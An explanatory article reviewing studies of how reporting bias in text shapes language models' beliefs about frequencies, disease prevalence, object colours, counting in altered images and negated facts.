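Someone guessing the next word in a newspaper sentence that begins "The person is" would probably prefer "missing" or "dead" to "breathing", despite knowing that people breathe all day. A language model's completion is the same kind of guess, so even a model with perfect information about how often things happen should complete the sentence the way writers do.

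Shwartz and Choi acknowledged that the scores "don't represent frequency or probability", but noted that researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility. Their experiment is good evidence against that use, but much weaker evidence that a model has false beliefs about murder.

Shwartz and Choi compared the models with Google's counts from around 2006, but the models had trained on other collections. The comparison therefore does not establish whether a model exaggerated murder relative to its own training text, which would be a mistake even for a predictor of text. RoBERTa's collection included news, so its higher score for murder could reflect more murder stories.

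Asking a model directly can give a different answer from reading its probabilities, and the direct answer isn't always better. *Depth or Description?* (2026) compared the two methods on facts with known answers, using log loss (the −log *q* penalty used in training, where lower is better). The probabilities models gave to possible answers, pooled across models, had a loss of 0.30. The percentages models stated in words had a loss of 0.51, mainly because the models answered 0 or 100 on 89–99% of requests. However, the models were answering questions, which is a fairer test of knowledge than continuing a sentence about an unspecified person.

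### Predicting what happens next

Gordon and Van Durme had also argued that people are less likely to mention an outcome when it is certain. Shwartz and Choi therefore gave models an event followed by "As a result" and had them continue the text. After "The man turned on the faucet", one model wrote that the water started running in a steady stream, and another that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". In some continuations about a man who received a parking ticket, he was arrested.

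Some of these continuations came from random sampling among likely words, so a single strange one is weak evidence. The arrests are stronger evidence because they came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation.

To get a measurable result, Shwartz and Choi used the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test from 2012. Each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. In one item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the two possible effects are that she loses her appetite or that she pours milk in the bowl. The program joined the event to each answer with phrases such as "so" and "as a result", and chose the answer in the sentence to which the model gave the highest probability.

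Always choosing the more common answer position, without reading the question, would score 55%. The three GPT models did little better, at 58% to 61%, and the two versions of XLNet scored 55% and 43%. These low scores aren't evidence that the models preferred sensational outcomes. In the cereal example the mundane answer is wrong, so a preference for the unusual would have helped.

Shwartz and Choi then tried the remedy that Gordon and Van Durme had proposed, which was to use disconfirmed expectations. They added sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", and if a model rated that sentence highly, they counted it as support for her losing her appetite. The extra sentences lowered four models' scores by one to six points and raised the fifth's by one.

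For example, one model wrongly gave a high score to a statement that a cook had no onions left and yet, oddly, didn't get watery eyes. The "yet" makes no sense, because without onions there is no reason to expect watery eyes. But onions and watery eyes often appear together, and "not" had little effect on the models' scores, so the familiar word pair acted as a surface cue that led to the wrong answer. The failure is less informative about the original proposal, which was to collect such sentences from people who had really been surprised.

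COPA only requires choosing the more plausible answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) tested newer models that reason before answering on a graded version of this task. The models rated how likely an effect was on the same 0-to-100 scale that people had used, and their ratings diverged from people's. The study compares the models with people, who can themselves be wrong about how often things happen.

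### Colour words in Wikipedia

In their third experiment, Shwartz and Choi hid colour words in Wikipedia sentences and tested how often BERT and RoBERTa could predict them. The models were right 49% to 56% of the time, and 68% to 70% after further training on more than a million similar sentences.

The improvement shows that models can learn which colours Wikipedia's writers mention, but the answer key has the same bias as the text. The colour that most often came before "banana" was green. Shwartz and Choi admitted that their "truth" leaned towards the unusual, with entries such as "blue cat". Testing whether the extra training had made the models more accurate about the world would require human judgements of typical colours.

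### Who gets which disease

Misjudging how common a disease is can do harm, because a doctor's diagnosis depends partly on how likely each disease is for a given patient. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared how often text mentions a disease near a word for a demographic group, how common the disease is in that group, and how a model ranks the groups.

Chen and colleagues studied the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text used to train several open models. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens (words or parts of words) of terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They found consistent official US rates for only 15 of the diseases. To see how each model ranked the groups, they gave it ten kinds of sentence, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and compared its scores for different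 groups.

The three rankings had little in common. In the Pile, white people came first for 87 of the 89 diseases. In the official figures, Indigenous people had the highest rate for 10 of the 15. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, put Asian people first for all 15, although they had the lowest official rate of the five groups for 11 of those diseases.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For models trained only on the Pile, agreement with real rates was near zero. These models usually agreed better with the Pile's counts, especially on gender, but agreement with the counts on gender was weaker in larger models. Across the other models, which included versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, agreement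 with real rates ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. Later training to follow instructions, or on medical text, didn't bring the rankings into agreement with real rates.

Part of the mismatch between the Pile and the official figures comes from comparing counts with rates. The US has far more white than Indigenous people, so even a text that mentioned every patient once would mention white patients more. For diabetes, the Pile has 129,358 mentions near a word for white people and 13,062 near a word for Indigenous people, while the official rates are 860 and 2,350 per 10,000. Without each group's population, we can't tell from these numbers which group has more mentions per patient. Chen and colleagues also couldn't separate "white" as a description of people from phrases such as "white blood cells".

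Comparing two diseases in the same group avoids the population problem. In the Pile, heart attacks appear near a word for men 278,053 times and perforated ulcers 623 times, while the official rates for men are 400 and 500 per 10,000. Heart attacks are therefore mentioned about 560 times as often per real case. Some of that gap must come from vocabulary, because few people would call their ulcer "perforated", and the official figure probably covers ulcers of every kind.

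Model scores have the same weakness as completions of "The person is". Llama 3 ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for every one of the 15 diseases, which suggests that its scores reflected the group words more than the diseases. The base version of Mistral 7B reversed its ranking with the language of the question, putting women ahead of men for all 89 diseases in Chinese and men ahead of women for all 89 in French. American disease rates don't depend on the language of the question, so these scores can't be a stable estimate of them.

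Chen and colleagues noted that one could instead ask models for the rates, but they were interested in broader associations. These associations can matter even when a model can give the official figure, because a doctor may ask for a diagnosis without asking how common the disease is.

### Asking for the number

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots 21 questions about how common high blood pressure, diabetes, the nerve disease ALS and laryngeal cancer were in the US. They asked each question twice, in late 2023, and counted an answer as accurate if it was within 10% of the reference figure.

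| Chatbot | All questions | Common diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 76.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Google Bard | 50.0% | 63.6% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 45.2% | 72.7% | 15.0% |

These results are much better than the rankings in *Cross-Care* would suggest. A model asked directly for a disease's rate doesn't have to infer it from how often people mention the disease, because some of its training text states the rate. Its accuracy then depends on whether somebody has published the figure and how many others have repeated it. That would explain why the chatbots did worse on rare diseases, although the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT-3.5. When the researchers supplied ChatGPT-4 with documents containing the answers, its accuracy rose to 89.5%.

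A model's score on well-known statistics may therefore reflect recall more than an ability to estimate. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tries to separate the two by testing models on figures they are unlikely to have seen, which it calculates from large observational datasets. For example, many sources report the share of Americans with diabetes, but hardly any report the share among people with a particular combination of three characteristics. Models' recall of country statistics is similarly uneven. *WorldBench*, which checks models against World Bank data, found error rates 1.5 times higher for some regions than for others.

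The wording of a request can also change the answer. Gapminder's *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology* describes a test of 365 questions about the world, each in 108 versions. One question is what share of the world's waste North America generates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer, around 14%, when asked to explain its reasoning in steps, but chose 42% when asked to write text for a museum poster. The model could produce the right answer, but the request for something eye-catching apparently led it to choose a more dramatic number.

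### Inventing a typical patient

Researchers can also ask a model to make up people and count the results. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) had five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 100 patient cases for each of ten diseases, and instructed them to follow real US distributions by race. All five models departed significantly from those distributions for every disease.

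The models may still have learned the correct rates. If 60% of patients with a disease belong to one group, and a model picks the most likely group each time it invents a patient, all of its patients will belong to that group. The error comes from choosing the most typical case every time, which is almost the opposite of favouring newsworthy cases.

The workers that language models invent show some of this pattern. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared model-written profiles in 41 occupations with US labour statistics and found too few women in jobs that men dominate and too many in jobs that women dominate. But *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), which used stories about 106 occupations, found that women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only 5. That looks more like an overcorrection in later training than something learned from ordinary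 text.

### Do newer models still favour the newsworthy?

The evidence doesn't show that language models' estimates lean consistently in one direction, and most of it concerns models released between 2023 and 2025. News coverage is still extremely skewed. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the share of US deaths from each of 15 causes with the share of coverage each received in three large news outlets. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times its share.

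An obvious test is to ask current models what share of deaths each cause accounts for and see whether their errors follow the coverage. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test. Models may do well on it, since official tables of these figures are easy to find.

War forecasts come closest to such a test. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries. The number ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova then gave Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level. The share of cases in which each model answered yes follows from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports:

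| Articles per conflict event | Deaths really rose | Llama 3.3 said yes | GPT-4o said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer (7 countries) | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| 2 to 10 (11 countries) | 22% | 64% | 39% |
| More than 10 (4 countries) | 4% | 29% | 0% |

The models answered yes least often for the countries in the bottom row, and the order matches what really happened. If heavy coverage simply made violence seem more likely, they would have answered yes most often for those countries. As Nemkova stresses, the models sorted countries into types without telling calm months from violent ones, but they had only the country's name and the dates. Adding the number of conflict events in the previous three months made their overall scores worse.

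Both models predicted too many escalations. Over all 660 cases, Llama 3.3 answered yes 69% of the time and GPT-4o 41%, while deaths rose in 20%. The models may lean towards predicting dramatic events, or they may tend to say yes when asked whether fighting in a named war zone will get worse. Asking instead whether deaths would stay level or fall would help to separate the two explanations.

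## The typical colours of objects

The usual colours of objects are easier to check than estimates of how often people think or blink, for which nobody has exact figures. Almost anyone can say that carrots are usually orange, so researchers can get the right answers from people and compare them with estimates from text and models. Writers also often leave the usual colour out, as in Gordon and Van Durme's example of the yellow pencil.

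The standard example is the banana. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's counts of phrases in digitised books. Writers have a reason to mention green because it means the banana isn't ripe.

### Why people mention unusual colours

*Remarkable Features* (Bergey, 2023) describes laboratory studies in which people almost always call a blue banana "a blue banana" and almost never call a yellow one "a yellow banana". *When redundancy is useful* (2019) explains this with a mathematical model of a speaker who considers how much an extra word would help the listener. In the model, the word "banana" fits some bananas better than others, with illustrative values of 0.9 for a yellow banana, 0.35 for a brown one and 0.1 for a blue one. A listener who hears "banana" will easily find the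 yellow one, so naming its colour adds little, but naming the colour of the blue one helps a lot because "banana" alone describes it poorly.

Bergey tested whether people also mostly mention atypical features in everyday speech, using recordings of 64 children with their caregivers in the Chicago area and of conversations between British adults. The study extracted adjective-noun pairs, such as "red onion" and "wooden shoe", and asked online workers questions like "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?" The workers answered on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always", with "about half the time" in the middle. Pairs from both groups of speakers were typically rated a little under one point below the middle, close to "sometimes". Caregivers mentioned typical features slightly more often to younger children, but even with them they mostly mentioned atypical ones.

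### Asking people for the right answers

Paik and colleagues avoided the biased answer key of Shwartz and Choi's colour test by asking people what colours objects typically are. Their Color Dataset (CoDa) covers 521 everyday objects and the 11 basic English colour words. They considered measuring colours from photographs, but found that lighting varied too much and that pixel values didn't match well with the colours people see.

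Online workers saw the name of an object and rated how often it appears in each colour, from 1 to 5. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected batches in which spinach came out as less than half green. They then converted each object's ratings into shares that add up to 100%, averaged the workers' answers, and used a clustering program to sort the objects into three groups:

| Group | Objects | Examples |
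|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 198 | carrot, spinach |
| Several typical colours | 208 | apple, street light |
| Any colour | 115 | shirt, car |

The shares are unreliable estimates of how often objects have each colour. Lemons came out as 73% yellow and carrots as 80% orange, which is surely too low for both. The workers chose an average of about six colours per object, and every rating for an unlikely colour lowers the usual colour's share. The top colour is more reliable than the exact shares, so the easiest score to interpret is how often a model's top colour matches people's.

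### Small models did no better than counting

Paik and colleagues first looked at Google Books counts, where a colour word came directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions for single-colour objects, 9.7% for objects with several colours and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. The maxim of quantity predicts this increase.

For 43.9% of single-colour objects, the colour that writers named most often was the right one. Random guessing among 11 colours would be right for 9%. The banana is one of the worse cases, but the most frequently named colour was still wrong for more than half of the objects.

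Some of these errors are not caused by people leaving out the obvious. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* that the colour most often paired with "penguin" in Wikipedia is blue. This is because "blue penguin" is the name of a species with its own article.

Paik and colleagues tested versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on sentences such as "Most bananas are", followed by a colour. On single-colour objects, the best RoBERTa model got 42.9% right, the best GPT-2 model 40.4% and the best ALBERT model 34.3%. All three scored below the 43.9% achieved by counting phrases.

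The models' rankings of the 11 colours were also closer to the text counts than to people's answers. For single-colour objects, their average correlation was 0.63 with the text counts and 0.40 with people's answers, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits how well a model can understand language.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They expected single-colour objects to be hardest for the models, because writers mention those colours least. The models' correlation with people was lowest for that group, but only slightly, at 0.40 compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for the other two. They also reported that the models amplified the bias, meaning that the models' rankings were further from people's than the text counts were. This was true of the average over all the text-only models, but the best RoBERTa model was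 closer to people than the counts were.

### Do pictures help, and does size?

If the problem is that writers leave colours out, training on pictures should help. Paik and colleagues tested this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can't complete sentences, so they trained a small extra network to predict an object's colours from each model's internal representation of its name, and tested it on objects left out of training. With 311 training objects, the correlation between the network's predictions and people's judgements was 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

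CLIP had trained on different text as well as on pictures, though, and captions may mention colours more usefully than books do. To try to separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model from scratch on only the caption text used for Oscar, a model that learns from images and captions together. The caption-only model's colour predictions matched the human ratings in CoDa better than ordinary BERT's did, so part of the benefit came from the kind of text. Oscar's predictions matched them better still, so the pictures seem to have helped too.

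Zhang and colleagues also built a larger test, ViComTe, which covers colour, shape, material, size and which objects appear together. Its answers come mostly from people's descriptions of images. For single-colour objects, its top colour matched CoDa's 80.2% of the time, compared with 35.5% for colours taken from Wikipedia.

Their paper became known for another finding, that making a model bigger didn't help. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared only the "base" and "large" versions of BERT and Oscar, and large BERT is about three times the size of base BERT. With ordinary prompts, large BERT did much better on colour than base BERT (30.3% compared with 11.7%), while large Oscar did worse than base Oscar.

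The case against larger models doing better depends more on the results after prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt automatically to get better answers. Tuning raised base BERT from 11.7% to 47.4%, but large BERT stayed at 30.3%, and its correlation and spread were also unchanged to the last digit. Either tuning had no effect on large BERT's colour results, or the published table repeats the untuned figures by mistake.

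### Larger models reverse the result

Liu and colleagues gave the CoDa questions to much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", and the model's answer was whichever of the 11 colours it gave the highest probability. In some tests the prompt began with five other objects and their correct colours. The table shows the results for single-colour objects. The correlations are from the tests with five examples, and the GPT-3 model sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI hadn't published them.

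| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct, no examples | Correct, five examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 20.2% | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 30.8% | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 39.9% | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 71.2% | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 | 34.8% | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 | 44.4% | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
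| PaLM | 540 | 53.0% | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The largest models scored almost twice as high as the text counts, so they must often have departed from the surface cue, which here is the colour that most often appears next to the object's name. Following the cue gives the right answer for 87 of the 198 objects (43.9%) and the wrong one for the other 111. The largest GPT-3 model, given five examples, was right on 163. Even if those included all 87 objects for which the cue is right, the model must have been right on at least 76 of the 111 for which the most frequent colour in the books was wrong.

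Liu and colleagues noted in the last two columns that as the GPT-3 models grew, their rankings first moved closer to the text counts and then slightly away from them. PaLM's rankings moved away from the counts from the start, while both families' rankings moved steadily closer to people's. They think the smallest models haven't learned even the word pairs properly, medium-sized ones have, and the largest have learned something better. If larger models were only better at memorising which words appear together, their agreement with the counts should have kept rising.

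The two trends aren't independent evidence, though. People's own rankings correlate at about 0.42 with the counts for these objects, so a model that matched people perfectly would have the same correlation. Any model that gets close enough to people's rankings has to move away from the counts. PaLM's correlation with the counts, at 0.57, was still noticeably higher than people's.

The remaining errors don't look like reporting bias either. Liu and colleagues listed ten randomly chosen mistakes by the largest PaLM model, and thought that nine were at least partly due to the question or the answer key. For example, PaLM's answer was yellow for mangoes, where CoDa has orange, and white for sinks, where CoDa has grey. The one clear mistake was its answer that most picnic baskets are red. Because so many of the errors are open to dispute, later models have little room to improve on the single-colour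 questions.

### How much depended on the prompt

The small and large models were not tested in quite the same way. For the small models, Paik and colleagues wrote roughly ten prompts and, for each object, kept the one that produced the colour ranking closest to people's. This inflated the small models' scores, because the prompts were selected using the same human answers the models were scored against. A model that guessed at random, independently for each of ten prompts, would name the right colour at least once for about 61% of objects. The actual boost was smaller, because a model tends to give similar answers to similar prompts.

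When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa their single prompt, its accuracy over all 521 objects fell from 37.6% to 7.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Five examples raised it only to 15.4%. The large models' advantage is therefore even bigger when the comparison is on equal terms.

However, the 7.3% score probably understates what RoBERTa had learned about colours, since it scored much higher with other prompts. Larger models may do better partly because they are better at using the prompt. RoBERTa ranked green first even for a sentence that began "It is commonly known that most bananas", where a reader would expect the usual colour.

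The largest GPT-3 model's answers changed with the quantifier. Without examples, it gave the typical colour for 55.5% of all objects when the prompt had "most", 27.3% with "some", 22.5% with "few" and 14.0% with "no". The drop is desirable because "few bananas have the color yellow" would be false. This drop suggests that the model had learned which colours go with claims about most things of a kind, and not just which colours appear near the noun. Rewording the prompt while keeping "most" could raise the score to 62.2%.

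The five examples probably worked in a similar way. They made it clear that the question was about ordinary colours, though they didn't contain the answer. They raised the largest PaLM model's score on single-colour objects by 28 points and had no effect on the smallest GPT-3 model's, as you would expect if examples help a model use what it has already learned.

### Where the colours came from

Liu and colleagues compared the models with Google Books because they couldn't see most of the models' training text. Google Books is an imperfect substitute, since even its colour counts and Wikipedia's have a correlation of only 0.67. A model that seems to be moving away from text might just be moving towards its own training text, where yellow bananas could be more common. Liu and colleagues doubted that the collections differed enough to explain scores above 80%, and PaLM's correlation with the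 Wikipedia counts also fell as the model got larger.

A more serious possibility is that the training text states the colours outright. The counts include only colours that come directly before the noun, so they miss "Bananas are yellow when ripe" and a colour mentioned two sentences later. Encyclopedias and books for small children contain plenty of such statements, and a large model can memorise more of them than a small one. Liu and colleagues raised this possibility, and their experiment can't rule it out.

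A model could get the colour of bananas right by working it out from many indirect hints or by remembering a sentence from a picture book. Either would show that a large model can overcome the misleading word pairs in its training text. But the colour results only weakly support the claim that models can learn what nobody writes down, because people do write down the colours of common objects, just not very often. To test that claim properly, researchers would have to search a model's actual training text for every statement of an object's colour, and then test the model on objects for which there are none.

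Web pages also specify exact colours with codes, such as #FFFFFF for white. Readers don't normally see these codes, but the codes can appear in the same file as text about the thing shown. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly it associated 71 such codes with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's, compared with 0.93 between two groups of people.

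GPT-4 did best on concepts with a few strongly associated colours. People also agreed with each other most on those concepts, so they may be easier. But if reporting bias were still the main obstacle, a model would probably do badly on them, because writers seldom mention a colour that is obvious. Mukherjee and colleagues describe GPT-4 as a model of both images and text, so the result can't show how much it learned from text alone.

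GPT-3 is also unlikely to have been trained on the test, because Paik and colleagues released CoDa in October 2021 and the training data of the largest GPT-3 model ended that June. That model's training data was newer than the smaller GPT-3 models' data, though, so size wasn't the only difference. The PaLM models are a cleaner comparison, and they also improved with each increase in size.

Bergey's work suggests that the improvement isn't limited to colour. The study compared people's ratings of pairs such as "brown cow" with the results of three language models. The simplest was word2vec, which represents each word by the words that appear near it. Its results correlated with people's ratings at 0.05 when trained on parents' speech to children and at 0.34 when trained on Wikipedia. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, a later paper on the same data, reports that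 BERT also did poorly and that only GPT-3 succeeded.

But the three models didn't get the same question. Bergey gave BERT phrases such as "____ apple" and looked at which adjectives it put in the blank, where writers mostly mention something unusual. GPT-3 got the same question as the human raters, with the same seven answers to choose from. It might have done much worse at filling the blank, so the comparison doesn't show whether it did better because of the model or because of the question.

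### What happens when the picture shows a blue strawberry

Newer vision-language models take an image along with a question, which allows a different kind of test. When a model correctly answers "red" about a strawberry in an ordinary photograph, it may be using the picture or what it has learned about strawberries. Researchers can find out which by changing the picture.

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on recoloured pictures of 575 objects. The models answered questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry. They named the colour in the picture 82% to 84% of the time, close to their scores on normal pictures, so they weren't just repeating the usual colour.

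With a normal picture, the models answered "What color are most strawberries?" correctly 84% to 87% of the time. With a recoloured picture, their accuracy fell, surprisingly, to between 38% and 47%, because they often gave the colour in the picture even though the question asked about "most" strawberries.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found the same thing in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. When they asked what colour a strawberry "usually" is, accuracy was at least 91.7% with a normal picture and between 17.7% and 55.7% with a recoloured one. The larger Qwen-VL model did better on recoloured pictures, with the 7-billion version scoring 55.7% and the 3-billion version 17.7%. But LLaVA-NeXT, also with 7 billion parameters, scored only 21.7%, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

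Lietzow and colleagues then took cases in which a model correctly gave either the pictured colour or the usual one, depending on the question, and switched off a small set of attention heads (2.5% to 4.8% of the total), the components that pass information from one part of the input to another. Without them, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture, while the answers about the picture hardly changed. So these models do store the usual colour, but they need a small set of heads to use it in their answers.

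Other models make the opposite mistake and name a colour that the image doesn't show. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) took black-and-white line drawings, coloured in anything from none to all of the object, and asked what colour the object "in the image" was. For uncoloured drawings, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour 15% to 25% of the time. These models did so only for objects with a well-known colour, such as apples, and not for plain shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 never did it, and neither did any of the 173 people in the study.

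The difference was larger when a fifth of the drawing was coloured in. If the colour was the object's usual one, all five models, including Opus, gave it as the answer for most objects. People still said "white" about 70% of the time, whether the colour was usual or not. There isn't a single correct answer for a partly coloured drawing, but the models were clearly more likely to name the colour if it was the object's usual one.

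Models depend on the usual answer even more when they have to count. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pictures of objects with their normal number of parts and on altered pictures with a different number. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the normal number. The proprietary models, which are presumably larger, did worse than the best open ones.

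*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found a bigger effect with familiar subjects such as animals and the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time recognised the subjects and counted correctly in unaltered pictures, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from the usual version.

The results for colour and counting plausibly differ because some answers are easier to read from the picture than others. A strawberry that is blue all over is clearly blue, and the models mostly said so when asked about that strawberry. An extra leg or stripe is easier to miss, and a blank drawing shows no colour to report, so models may be more likely to give the usual answer in these cases. On normal pictures, every item is cue-consistent, so a model that always gave the usual number without counting would score 100%.

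## Facts about what is not the case

Children's books state that bananas are yellow, but hardly any book states that lions do not live in the sea. Lions live in a few kinds of place and are absent from all the others, including the sky, desks and cars, so nobody could list every true negative statement about them. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, a writer has a reason to state a negative fact only when a reader might think otherwise.

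### Which negatives people write

*Can large language models generate salient negative statements?* (Arnaout and Razniewski, 2023) gives two true statements about penguins as examples. "Penguins can't fly" is worth saying because most birds can, but "Penguins can't run for presidency" isn't, because nobody supposed that they could. The negative statements people write are therefore a skewed sample of the true ones. People presumably write "can't fly" about penguins much more often than about hamsters, so the phrase appears mostly near birds, the animals best known for flying.

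Negation itself is common. According to counts cited in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026), more than 28% of sentences in books and about 9% of those in Wikipedia contain some form of negation. Many of these sentences are about particular events, such as "She did not manage to open it", so a model can train on plenty of negation and still see few of the negative facts that researchers test it on.

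Even people find it hard to produce good negative statements on request. Arnaout and Razniewski collected statements about 50 subjects, from Tom Cruise to jogging, and an expert judged whether each was correct and truly negative. Among the top five statements for each subject, 69% of those written by online workers met both criteria, compared with 60% of ChatGPT's, or 66% when its prompt included three examples. Some of the failures had a negative word but a positive meaning, such as "lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites".

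The best method, at 75%, used a database to find things that were true of similar subjects but not of the one in question. For example, Stephen Hawking never won the Nobel Prize in physics. This is worth stating because Einstein and Planck did, so readers might expect that Hawking had too.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Early tests of what language models had learned mostly used affirmative statements. One of them, LAMA, has fill-in-the-blank items such as "Birds can ___". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" or a similar word to make 42,867 negated items, and gave both versions to five models. They reasoned that the right answers to the two versions should not overlap. These are some of the top answers from the larger BERT model:

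| Item | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can / cannot ___ | fly | fly |
| A beagle is / is not a type of ___ | dog | dog |
| Platonism is / is not named after ___ | Plato | Plato |
| Lexus is / is not owned by ___ | Toyota | Ferrari |

BERT gave "fly" a higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can" (about 74% versus 61%, if the published scores are natural logarithms).

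The full results were less uniform than these examples. The larger BERT's top answer stayed the same in 0.3% to 54.2% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. The average, weighted by the number of facts of each kind, was roughly 42%, compared with 75% for one version of ELMo, an older model. The rest of BERT's ranking usually changed little, with a correlation of about 0.85 or higher between the two versions of each statement for six of the eight kinds of fact.

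The overlap isn't an error rate, though. If a model's first answer was wrong, repeating it after "not" could be right. A changed answer could also be nonsense, as BERT's often were for dates of birth, where the overlap was 0.3%. Kassner and Schütze attribute these answers to how rarely people write that someone was not born in a particular year.

Predicting "Birds cannot fly" is also partly defensible, because when people deny something in writing, it is usually something readers assume, and readers assume that birds can fly. That defence doesn't work for "A beagle is not a dog", since hardly anyone has a reason to write it.

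The experiment shows why testing only affirmative items overstates what a model has learned. Suppose a program ignores the verb and fills in the word most strongly associated with the subject. Whenever that word is right for the affirmative item, which is cue-consistent, it is wrong for the negated one. Without negated items, researchers can't tell whether a model has learned that birds fly or only that "bird" goes with "fly".

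Kassner and Schütze found more evidence of the cue by putting a misleading word in front of items that BERT had answered correctly. After "Talk? Birds can", BERT's top answer was "talk". When they took the misleading word from BERT's lower-ranked answers, its accuracy fell by 30 to 100 percentage points, depending on the kind of fact.

### One fact in two formats

In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested later models on 4,000 commonsense statements, half true and half false. They used each statement in two formats, which they illustrate with an example about lions.

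In the yes/no format, the model should answer "no" to the question "do lions live in the ocean?" In the sentence format, it gets the keywords "lion, located at, ocean" and an instruction to write a short, factual sentence that fits common sense. It has to add the negation itself, as in "lions don't live in the ocean". A model that answered "no" to the question often wrote "Lions live in the ocean" from the keywords.

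A program marked the sentences by checking whether they contained a negation, which agreed with human judgement in 95% of 100 cases. The table shows accuracy when the prompt included ten solved examples, five of them negative:

| Model | Yes/no, true statements | Yes/no, false statements | Sentence, true statements | Sentence, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 80.8% | 97.6% | 28.2% |
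| GPT-3 | 74.7% | 66.9% | 30.9% | 79.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 84.1% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 61.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ChatGPT | 81.5% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 78.4% |

On false statements, Flan-T5 did 53 points worse at writing sentences than at answering questions, compared with a gap of only 7 points for ChatGPT. GPT-3 was an exception. When given ten examples, it added a negation to most of its sentences, true or false, and Chen and colleagues had no explanation for this.

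The high scores for sentences about true statements mean little by themselves, since a model that never wrote "not" would get them all right.

The models may have taken the keywords as things to connect, as a person might. To check, Chen and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 whether the keywords could form a true fact. Its accuracy was only 4 points lower than with ordinary questions, so the keyword format wasn't hard for it to interpret. But this prompt asks directly about truth, and the model may still have read the original prompt mainly as a request to connect the words.

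### Why the "not" goes missing

Chen and colleagues blamed two causes. One was that models take a statistical shortcut, asserting a link between words that often appear together. The researchers counted how often each pair of keywords appeared together in Wikipedia and in a collection of common-sense sentences. For the most frequent pairs, the three best models did especially well on true statements, but their scores on false ones dropped. For example, "worm" and "bird" often appear together, and text-davinci-002 wrote "Worms can eat birds."

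This is fairly good evidence of a surface cue, because the same word pairs helped on one half of the test and hurt on the other. But the group of frequent false pairs had only 126 items, and some may be harder for other reasons. The worm statement, for example, is a true statement with the roles reversed.

The evidence is weaker for the other proposed cause, that people under-report negatives. When Chen and colleagues kept five positive examples in the prompt and increased the negative ones from five to fifteen, text-davinci-002 got better at false statements without getting worse at true ones. The added examples may have compensated for too few negatives in the training text, or they may have clarified the task by showing that the sentence could contain "not". Testing directly whether under-reporting is the cause would require changing the training text.

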